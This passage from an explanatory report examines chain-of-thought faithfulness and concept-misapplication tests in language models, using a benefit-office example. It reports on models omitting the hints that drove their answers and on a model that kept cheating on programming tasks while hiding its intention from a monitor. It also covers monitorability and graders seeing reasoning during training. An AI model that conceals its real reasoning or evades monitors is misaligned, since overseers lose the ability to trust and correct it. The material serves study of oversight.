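Across all the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. This overlap alone does not show that the models share errors, because two good judges should both accept accurate translations. The expert's sample is more informative. It included 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Gemini rejected two of these but accepted three that the expert found wrong. In this small sample, Gemini missed at least as many of GPT-5.2's errors as it caught. Zhang and colleagues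 warn that agreement between the models is not independent confirmation, and cite research showing that different language models make correlated errors.

Both models may misread a term in the same way more often outside textbooks. Most terms in a topology textbook have a standard meaning, which models have probably learned correctly. When a rule or contract gives an ordinary word a special meaning, similar training data could lead both models to assume the ordinary meaning, especially if neither sees the definition, as in Wu and Xiao's contract tests. Showing them the definition would then probably help more than adding a third model.

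## Whether the written steps carry the model's reasoning

A chain of thought can be correct at every step, with every term used as intended, and still not show how the model reached its answer. The third income chain is unfaithful in this way, because the refusal came from the hint about the caseworker rather than the steps.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three forms of unfaithfulness and match each with a kind of test. No single test detects all three. The middle column gives an example of each form, using the benefit applicant.

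| Form of unfaithfulness | For the applicant | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons that fit it | The refusal comes from the remark about the caseworker | Plant a hint and see whether the chain mentions it |
| Writing the chain gives the model room to compute, but the words do not reflect the computation | The model would reach the same verdict after writing other text | Remove or change steps and see whether the answer changes |
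| The exact wording carries information that readers cannot see | The verdict depends on which of two synonyms a step uses | Reword the steps and see whether accuracy falls |

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried several such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut chains short and made the model answer at once, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the steps, or replaced the whole chain with dots. On some multiple-choice tasks the answer often changed when they cut or corrupted the chain, and on others it rarely did. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their chains than smaller ones. Rewording did not lower accuracy, so the chains' benefit did not seem to come from their exact wording. Dots did not raise accuracy compared with using no chain, so the extra computation alone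 did not seem to explain the benefit either.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If a tester cuts the income chain after the definition and the model still refuses the applicant, the model didn't need to write the later steps. It may still have reasoned as they describe, because comparing 34,000 with 30,000 is easy to do without writing it down. If the applicant also lives outside the district the benefit covers, either fact is enough to refuse her, so removing one of the two steps doesn't change the answer, even if the model used both.

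*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures separately whether a step is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient. It also cites a 2026 experiment that corrupted steps and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. Corruption had no effect past a point 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. The answer was probably fixed by then, so the last steps would be a poor place to look for the reasons behind it.

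Editing the written steps doesn't remove the model's knowledge, so the model may supply a deleted fact from memory. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek and colleagues instead train the model to forget what a step states, then check whether its answer changes. This is a stronger test of whether the answer depends on that content, but the training can also damage related knowledge.

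### Planting a hint

A tester can also add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes and the chain never mentions the addition, the chain has left out a cause of the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested how biased prompts affect a model's written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they ordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". With ordinary examples, the model correctly took "the eighteen" to mean the 18-yard box and called the sentence plausible. When every example had the answer A, and A was "implausible" for this question, the model wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf, and chose A.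 On a set of 13 tasks, biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

Someone reading that chain would conclude that the model had misread a word, and might add a definition to the prompt. That could fail, because the pattern of answers had led to the misreading, and the model might produce another justification for A.

Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which had not been trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged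 it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited the model to agree with the user (53.9%). The remark about the caseworker is much like the second kind.

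Most reasoning models write a long chain and then a shorter answer for the user. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though the answers might omit it just because they are short. An applicant who sees only the final explanation would usually not learn of the hint.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. In an earlier study, Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement with the user, two of the classifiers agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful, though the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to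 be explained by the choice of classifier.

How often a model acknowledges hints also depends on the kind of hint, so a single acknowledgement rate can hide differences. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a broader objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Copying a suggested answer takes almost no work, so a model can do it without mentioning it. If a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the chain has to contain much of that reasoning, and a reader can learn a lot from it even if it is incomplete. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The objection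 applies only weakly to the benefit case, because following the caseworker's expectation is as easy as copying a suggested answer. It would apply better if the model had to add up an applicant's income from a year of irregular payments.

### A proposed score for silent failures

Hint tests need a new prompt for each suspected influence. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score individual solutions to mathematics problems without a hint or the correct answer. A silent reasoning failure is a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning. In the paper's example, a shop buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The model's written solution miscalculates 55 − 40 as 10, then adds an unexplained "adjustment" of $5 to reach the correct profit of $15.

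The score combines four quantities between 0 and 1:

- *step validity*, from a step checker;
- *support for the answer*, which combines a verifier's judgement that the chain implies the answer with a test of whether changing an important step changes the answer as predicted;
- *consensus*, which is high if most of 16 newly sampled solutions have the same answer; and
- *stability*, which is high if the solutions with that answer also use similar reasoning.

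The score is a weighted geometric mean, multiplied by 100. With equal weights and values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 100 × (0.9³ × 0.1)^(1/4), or about 52, while the ordinary average would give 70. If any value is 0, the score is practically 0, so agreement among the samples cannot fully make up for a chain that has no effect on the answer.

Shukla and colleagues also require each edit to change only one claim. The tester must record how the answer should change before seeing whether it does, so that they can't keep only the edits that happened to work. If no program can check an edit, two validators must accept it. A solution gets no score unless at least two edits pass. If each proposed edit has a 55% chance of passing, independently of the others, fewer than two pass 42.5% of the time with three proposals and 13.1% of the time with five.

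The score has no experimental support yet. Shukla and colleagues plan a study of 2,400 solutions, but the entries in their results table are still marked as planned. They limit their claims to the written text because even a strong response to an edit does not show everything the model computed.

The score could catch the unused steps in the income chain if someone extended it beyond mathematics, because replacing 34,000 with 24,000 would not change a verdict that came from the hint. The consistent misreading would also score well. If a model always takes "income" to mean take-home pay, its samples agree, a step checker with the same reading approves each step, and changing 27,500 to 32,500 changes the verdict. That chain is faithful because it accurately shows how the model reached its answer, including the mistake.

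### What developers report about current models

By October 2026, the leading developers had all published something about their newest models' chains of thought, but Davies and Bearman found that none had reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking from its internal audits, which show that the problem persists but that more powerful models do better. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful than an earlier model in some situations. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. Because the companies use different tests, readers cannot tell from the results whose chains are most faithful.

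Much of this reporting concerns monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. A monitor can predict misconduct even from an incomplete chain of thought. In that work, models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. A small model that reasoned for longer could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

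OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it violates safety restrictions less often. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how often Astra's written reasoning misleads in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in the wording of unrelated text.

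According to Davies and Bearman, Astra can also do many more tasks without a chain. This weakens METR's reply to the hint tests, because that reply depends on tasks being too hard to do without written reasoning. Press reports attributed the change to a "looped" design, which lets a model reason more internally before it writes each token, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Google DeepMind also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, but still found the chains legible and informative.

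### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Another kind of experiment controls what a model learns to write. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, trained small models from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025). Each training example had a maze, a trace and a solution. The trace came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of places to explore and repeatedly expands the most promising one. Each line of the trace records one operation of the algorithm, so a program can check whether the trace is a valid run of A\* on that maze.

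Models trained on correct traces solved far more mazes than models trained on solutions alone. However, they often wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path, so correct paths did not depend on valid traces. The researchers then paired each maze with the trace from another maze chosen at random. These traces still looked like A\* but contained no information about the maze to be solved. Models trained on them did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

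The trace therefore helped these models without describing how they found the path. One possible reason is that each extra token gives a model another round of computation before it answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) showed that suitably trained models can use even a row of dots this way.

This result may not apply directly to a chat model's reasoning. The maze models never learned a language, so a line of the trace had no meaning for them beyond its role in the task. A large language model first learns from a huge amount of text in which earlier sentences affect later ones, and it probably processes its own chain in much the same way. Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a language model's chains with dots did not help it, while corrupting its steps changed many of its answers. The maze experiment also shows only that a model can perform well without meaningful traces,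 so a model trained on meaningful ones might still use their meaning.

A model may answer better after writing steps without using what the steps state, although people often infer that it does use them. Rewarding the model for correct answers does not ensure that it will.

### Tracing how a model adds

Researchers can sometimes compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of its network with an approximate copy built from features, units that respond to recognisable things such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how the features influenced one another and the final answer, and recorded these influences in an attribution graph. To test a graph, they suppressed some of its features in the original model and checked that the output changed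 as expected from the graph.

When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated the sum as near 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

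The model's description gives a correct way to add, but it doesn't accurately describe what the model did. The model probably learned to describe addition from human writing, while training separately shaped how it adds. However, the model gave this description after answering and had written no steps beforehand. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps might have contributed to the answer.

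Another case from the same work does concern a chain. The researchers asked for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down, and told the model they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine on its own. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The graph showed that it had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct result is 3. A step checker with a calculator could have caught the false value, but only the graph showed where it came from.

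Such tracing is far from routine. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph can take hours to interpret. The readable copy also omits part of the original computation, including what determines which earlier words the model attends to.

### Checking a step from its computational graph

Zhao and colleagues at Meta automated part of this work in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). Nobody has to interpret the graphs in their method, which works as follows:

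1. Replace parts of the model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) with readable features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did.
2. Build an attribution graph for each step that the model writes.
3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how strongly they are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step is correct.

The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored about 92% on artificial arithmetic problems and about 70% on grade-school word problems, better than methods that used only the model's output probabilities or its raw internal activity. The graphs also helped repair some errors. In one case, the model multiplied too early in an expression, and it got the right result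 after the researchers suppressed a feature related to multiplication.

The signs of error differed between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on one did poorly on another. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computation per step, and the experiments covered only one fairly small model. At 70%, the method could flag steps for review but not replace other checks.

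The classifier uses the model's internals, but it learns only to predict whether a step is labelled correct, as a process reward model does. Subtracting 6,500 from 34,000 may look equally sound in the graph whether the rule defines income before or after tax. A correct step would also be labelled correct even if the model later ignored it. To find out whether the verdict depends on that step, someone would have to trace the connection from the step to the verdict.

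### Whether training should reward readable reasoning

If a model's written steps do not always match its computation, a developer might try to train the model so that they do. In 2023, OpenAI argued that process supervision, which rewards each correct step, does something close to this because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Rewarding the final answer may instead reinforce a process that nobody would approve of and that is harder to inspect. Safer methods often reduce performance, but process supervision had improved it in mathematics, so OpenAI thought developers might adopt this method more readily.

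*o1 is a bad idea*, Abram Demski's 2024 criticism of OpenAI's first reasoning model, argues that when writing out steps improved GPT-4's answer, the improvement came mainly from what the steps meant, because nobody had trained GPT-4 to prompt itself cleverly. o1's training, however, reinforced whatever patterns in the steps led to better answers, including ones that people would not recognise as reasoning.

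In the comments, a reader suggested supervising o1's steps to make them correct, relevant and understandable. Demski replied that process supervision could help, particularly if it penalised a model whose answer changed when someone reworded its chain of thought. But he thought that rewarding understandable steps would prevent only chains that *look* unreadable, and he was worried about patterns the grader would miss. Byrnes had objected to process supervision on similar grounds.

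The results of Turpin and colleagues partly challenge Demski's picture of earlier models, because GPT-3.5 had no training like o1's and its written steps still left out the bias that had influenced its answers. But Demski's claim covered only chains of reasoning that improve the answer, and in those experiments the bias made the answers worse.

OpenAI has since become much more cautious about rewarding chains of thought. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning. One guideline, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitors that read it.

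Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that if training puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought, the chain may contain things that the model learns to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A grader that penalises those things in the chain removes the incentive to write them down, but not necessarily the incentive to act on them. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). After they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it still cheated but revealed the intention less often.

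Letting a grader see a model's chain of thought during training does not always visibly harm monitorability. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the chains in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It looked for damage to monitorability, and its analysis was reassuring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. However, accidental, partial exposure is a weak test of what would happen if a developer deliberately rewarded readable chains throughout training.

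Leaving the chain out of the training reward does not guarantee that it will be faithful either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which training on correct answers alone left accuracy unchanged but lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues found that such training made chains somewhat more faithful at first, but the gains then levelled off. When models learned to earn rewards by exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

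The disagreement is partly about the chain's purpose. OpenAI's 2023 argument is strongest when the steps are themselves the product, as in a mathematical solution, and a reader can check them without knowing what the model computed. Its 2026 guideline is meant to preserve the chain as evidence about the model, and rewarding steps for looking right makes that evidence less reliable. Demski's objection applies mainly to this second purpose. Using a checker to choose among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, avoids most of the conflict because it doesn't train the model that wrote them.

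Kim and colleagues' chess experiment falls between the two. Rewarding claims that a program has checked is better than rewarding claims for sounding plausible, and it made the written analysis agree with the chosen move again. But this agreement doesn't show that the analysis is faithful, because a model could choose the move first and then write an accurate analysis that supports it.

Developers can also measure the chain of thought without rewarding it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. If it discards models that do badly, the measurement still has some influence on the chains of thought that its remaining models produce, but much less than rewarding every step would.

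In the benefit office example, if training rewards the sentence "The rule defines income as income before tax", the model becomes more likely to write it in step 1, whether or not it uses the definition to reach the verdict. A correct definition in that step is then weaker evidence of how the model reached the verdict.

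## Testing a concept across cases and inside the model

A tester can examine a model's verdicts on many applicants instead of its written steps. Most verdicts reveal little about which meaning of "income" the model uses, because pay before tax and take-home pay usually lead to the same result. The informative verdicts are those on separating cases, which are inputs where the intended meaning and a rival meaning give different answers. If the rival is take-home pay, the separating cases are applicants who earn at least 30,000 before tax but less than 30,000 after tax.

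A random sample may contain few of these applicants. If they make up 5% of all applicants, a sample of 100 contains five on average, and a tester needs to sample 59 for a 95% chance of including at least one. If they make up 0.5%, the tester needs to sample 598, and a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none.

A tester who chooses the applicants needs at most one separating case for each rival, and one case can sometimes rule out several. Here are three invented applicants and four readings of "income":

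- Dan earns 31,000, pays 2,000 into a pension and takes home 24,000.
- Eve earns 26,000, pays 1,000 into a pension and takes home 20,500. Her partner earns 15,000.
- Finn earns 34,000, pays 1,000 into a pension and takes home 26,500.

| Reading of "income" | Dan | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay before tax (intended) | Refused | Qualifies | Refused |
| Take-home pay | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
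| Pay before tax, less pension contributions | Qualifies | Qualifies | Refused |
| Household pay before tax | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Dan's and Eve's cases are enough to rule out all three rivals. If a model approves both of them, Finn's case shows which of the two possible misreadings it is using. The set also identifies a model that approves everyone or refuses everyone.

Each case needs several runs, because a model may answer differently each time. A model that reads "income" as take-home pay in one run out of five would still get Dan's case right in all ten of ten runs about 11% of the time, and in all fourteen of fourteen runs about 4% of the time.

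Listing the rival readings is the hard part. One way to find them is to remove or change each qualifier in the definition. Changing "before tax" gives take-home pay, and changing "the applicant's" gives household pay. No list is complete, as the quus example showed, but in practice a tester needs only the misreadings that are likely to occur.

### Keystone questions

Teachers know most of the ways people misunderstand a concept. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal account of when an exam is a valid test.

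Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations people might have, and Fₗ the set language models might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that any interpretation in Fₕ that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*.

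If people read "income" only in the four ways shown in the table, Dan and Eve form a keystone set, so anyone who gets both right must have the intended reading. But a model that counts only the pay from an applicant's main job would also get both right, and it would wrongly approve someone who earns 20,000 in each of two jobs.

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every text in S right but its interpretation is not f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, exams designed for people are valid tests of models if Fₗ = Fₕ. It would be enough for Fₗ to be a subset of Fₕ. If Fₗ contains interpretations outside Fₕ, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on the rest of the exam, but its score may be weak evidence of how it uses the concepts elsewhere.

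In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then correctly stated that its own words did not rhyme.

### Defining a concept and using it

To look for such failures, the researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and tested whether models could also use what they had defined. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models did four tasks for each domain:

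- *Define* the concept. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.
- *Classify* examples as instances of the concept or not. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- *Generate* an instance under extra constraints, for example one that is about friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
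- *Edit* an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on the last three tasks, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. The paper reports overall rates of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classifications wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task only, to make 1 mean chance performance. For each domain, the table gives the ordinary error rate on all three tasks, averaged over the seven models.

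| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The doubling is a fair way to compare performance with chance, but readers can easily mistake 0.55 for failure on more than half of the questions. The doubling does not apply to the generation and editing rates, so halving those would understate the errors.

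The domains also differ in ways that a poor grasp of concepts doesn't easily explain. Game theory was the domain where models were best at classifying examples and worst at generating them. Some generation prompts asked for a 3 × 3 payoff table with no repeated numbers and, for example, exactly four Pareto optimal outcomes. A model can know what Pareto optimality is and still fail to construct such a table. Each model also wrote only one answer per concept, so its game theory generation rate is based on at most nine answers. In psychology, an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of three psychologists, although whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" may be open to dispute.

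### The missing human comparison

The paper's strongest claim is that these combinations of right and wrong answers cannot be reconciled with any human understanding of the concept, but the researchers did not give the tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and many people can recognise a slant rhyme without being able to define one. So even for humans, a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding.

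Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated both parts of this objection. To show that the tasks were not too hard for people, they printed examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But they chose those examples for that purpose, so the examples don't show how often people would fail on the full set.

To show that the result did not depend on using a definition alone, they also required correct answers to several classification questions before counting the keystone as passed. This only modestly raised the share of concepts for which a model answered all ten further questions correctly. That standard is demanding, though, because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

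The framework also doesn't allow for careless mistakes. If an interpretation includes every answer someone gives, a single mistake makes it differ from f\*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows up on one occasion. A child may fail a test because she misunderstood the wording, and a model may fail because of the prompt's format. The same work warns against comparisons in which people get instructions and practice trials but models get neither. For a useful comparison, researchers could select people who had defined a concept correctly, then give them and the models the same instructions and questions.

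The benefit office doesn't need that comparison, since an applicant who receives the wrong verdict is no better off if a person would have made the same mistake. The more useful result for the office is that a correct definition was weak evidence of correct use. A model that begins its chain of thought by correctly defining income has passed a test much like the definition task.

### Whether a model accepts its own examples

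The second procedure in the potemkin paper needs no expert labels and begins with a test of incoherence. Nine models each wrote five instances and five non-instances of every concept. In separate queries, the researchers showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. If a model writes what it calls a slant rhyme and then says it isn't one, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

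Overall, models contradicted themselves on 11% of the examples (0.22 on the doubled scale). The rate ranged from about 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than chance in game theory.

In the more general version, a model that answers a benchmark question correctly writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and grades its own answers. It also inserts subtle errors into those answers and grades the altered versions. Models gave the wrong grade 31% of the time (0.62 when doubled). Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, but the test doesn't count wrong answers that the model passes.

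That argument assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. But the grading prompt required answers to be completely correct, including the reasoning, so a model might reject a right answer for a minor gap in the explanation. It might also fail to insert a real error, then correctly accept the answer because its meaning had not changed. Either would count as a potemkin. This may help explain why the three reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, rarely contradicted themselves about examples but still had potemkin rates of 25% to 33% on the general test.

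Neither version can detect a consistent misreading. Suppose a model takes "income" to mean take-home pay. If the tester asks for an applicant with an income below 30,000, the model might invent someone who earns 34,000 and keeps 27,500. If the tester shows it this applicant later, the model will agree that her income is below 30,000.

### Tests on newer models

The models in that paper date from early 2025 or before. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the self-checking part to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It used 491 concepts from five benchmarks and added new kinds of test. In one, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then tries to answer its own version.

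Scores are corrected for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Average agreement was 0.89 for examples that a model had written as valid instances (about 94% before the correction) and 0.67 for invalid ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 on valid examples and 0.69 on invalid ones, so newer models still sometimes reject their own examples. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in the 2025 study, came close to perfect agreement on several of the tests that ask for examples or attributes. The concepts and prompts had changed between the two studies, so neither result is likely to be a fixed property of GPT-4o.

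Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' self-consistency with how often the models repeated a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After adjusting for scores on a medical exam, they found that more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. In their statistical model, a 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

One would expect this if some models apply a wrong idea consistently, but the evidence for that explanation is thin. Within a given model, consistency on a concept did not predict how many mistakes the model made with that concept, so the result depends mostly on a comparison of ten models. The relationship also weakened substantially when the researchers dropped a test of whether a model endorses its own incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could look consistent on such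 a test and also accept medical advice that omits a warning. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested something closer to the income problem. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software terms and made a false version of each by deleting one phrase or swapping some words for related ones. They then asked models whether each definition was correct. The last column of the table averages the other two figures, so a model that accepted everything or rejected everything would score 50% there.

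| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 64.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56.3% |

GPT-5.2 would have looked excellent if the researchers had tested it only on false definitions. It scored low on correct ones, partly because it applied a stricter standard than the official one. The prompt asked whether "this technical definition" was correct, without naming the official standard. In a sample of the criticisms GPT-5.2 with reasoning made when it wrongly rejected definitions, 62% were accurate but stricter than the standard required.

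Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 83.2% of definitions with swapped words but only 48.4% of those with a missing phrase. It often noticed the omission and accepted the definition anyway. One definition said that backup parts stay inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element. When the researchers removed "in a primary element", GPT-5.2 with reasoning restored the condition in its explanation and called the shortened definition correct. A model that supplies missing qualifiers from memory could approve "income is what the applicant receives" while assuming the usual tax treatment, regardless of what the rule says.

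The models also gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 did this for 20% of the sampled correct definitions it had accepted.

The gap between stating and applying a concept also varies widely between tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they use it to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. The largest gap was for a Llama model that recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On OpenToM the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third benchmark one model did better at the applied task. Changes such as prompting for step-by-step reasoning closed part of the gap, so in some failures the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use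 it.

None of these studies tests newer models on the original define, classify, generate and edit tasks. They support the narrower conclusion that models from late 2025 and early 2026 can still state a concept correctly but misapply it, and that how often this happens depends heavily on the questions.

### Reading a concept from activations

Tests on cases show what a model does with a concept, while tests on internals look for the concept in the model's computation. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from those numbers. In its simplest form it calculates

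p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, as in PRISM's training penalty.

To build a probe for the income example, a tester could collect many uses of "income", label each one 1 if it meant pay before tax and 0 if it meant take-home pay, and fit w and b to the labels. The tester would then measure the probe's accuracy on uses left out of the fitting. An accurate probe could detect when a chain had switched to the wrong sense, even if every sentence read well.

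According to *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a probe that predicts well in many contexts is evidence that the activations contain information about the concept. To support the stronger claim that the model uses an internal variable tied to that concept, researchers must change the activations and find that the model's behaviour changes systematically.

The difference matters in the benefit example because the application states both the applicant's pay and her tax. A model that reads the application probably represents pay before tax somewhere, whichever figure it uses to reach the verdict. A probe could therefore recover the pre-tax figure of 34,000 from a model that compares the after-tax figure of 27,500 with the limit. A complex enough probe might even compute a quantity that the model never did, for instance by subtracting the tax from the pay.

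### Changing the concept and watching the verdict

An intervention tests use more directly. For the income example, it could go like this:

1. Run the model on an applicant who earns 34,000 and keeps 27,500. Suppose it correctly refuses her.
2. Run it on a second applicant who earns 29,000 and also keeps 27,500, because she pays less tax. Save the activations that seem to represent pay before tax.
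3. Run the first application again, replacing the matching activations with the saved ones.
4. See whether the verdict changes from refusal to approval.

Take-home pay is the same in both applications, so a change in the verdict suggests that the model relies on the replaced activations for something else, most likely pay before tax. The tester should also replace the same number of unrelated activations, because any large disturbance can change an answer by disrupting the computation. If the verdict stays the same, the model may not use pay before tax, or it may keep a second copy of the figure that the tester didn't replace.

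Even a clear change doesn't prove that the tester has named the activations correctly. They might represent the largest amount in the application, which was pay before tax in every case the tester tried. Replacing them would then change the verdict in the same way. To tell the two apart, the tester needs an application in which another amount is larger, such as one from a person who earns 20,000 and has 80,000 in savings. This is another separating case, but it tests the meaning of a feature inside the model rather than a word in its output.

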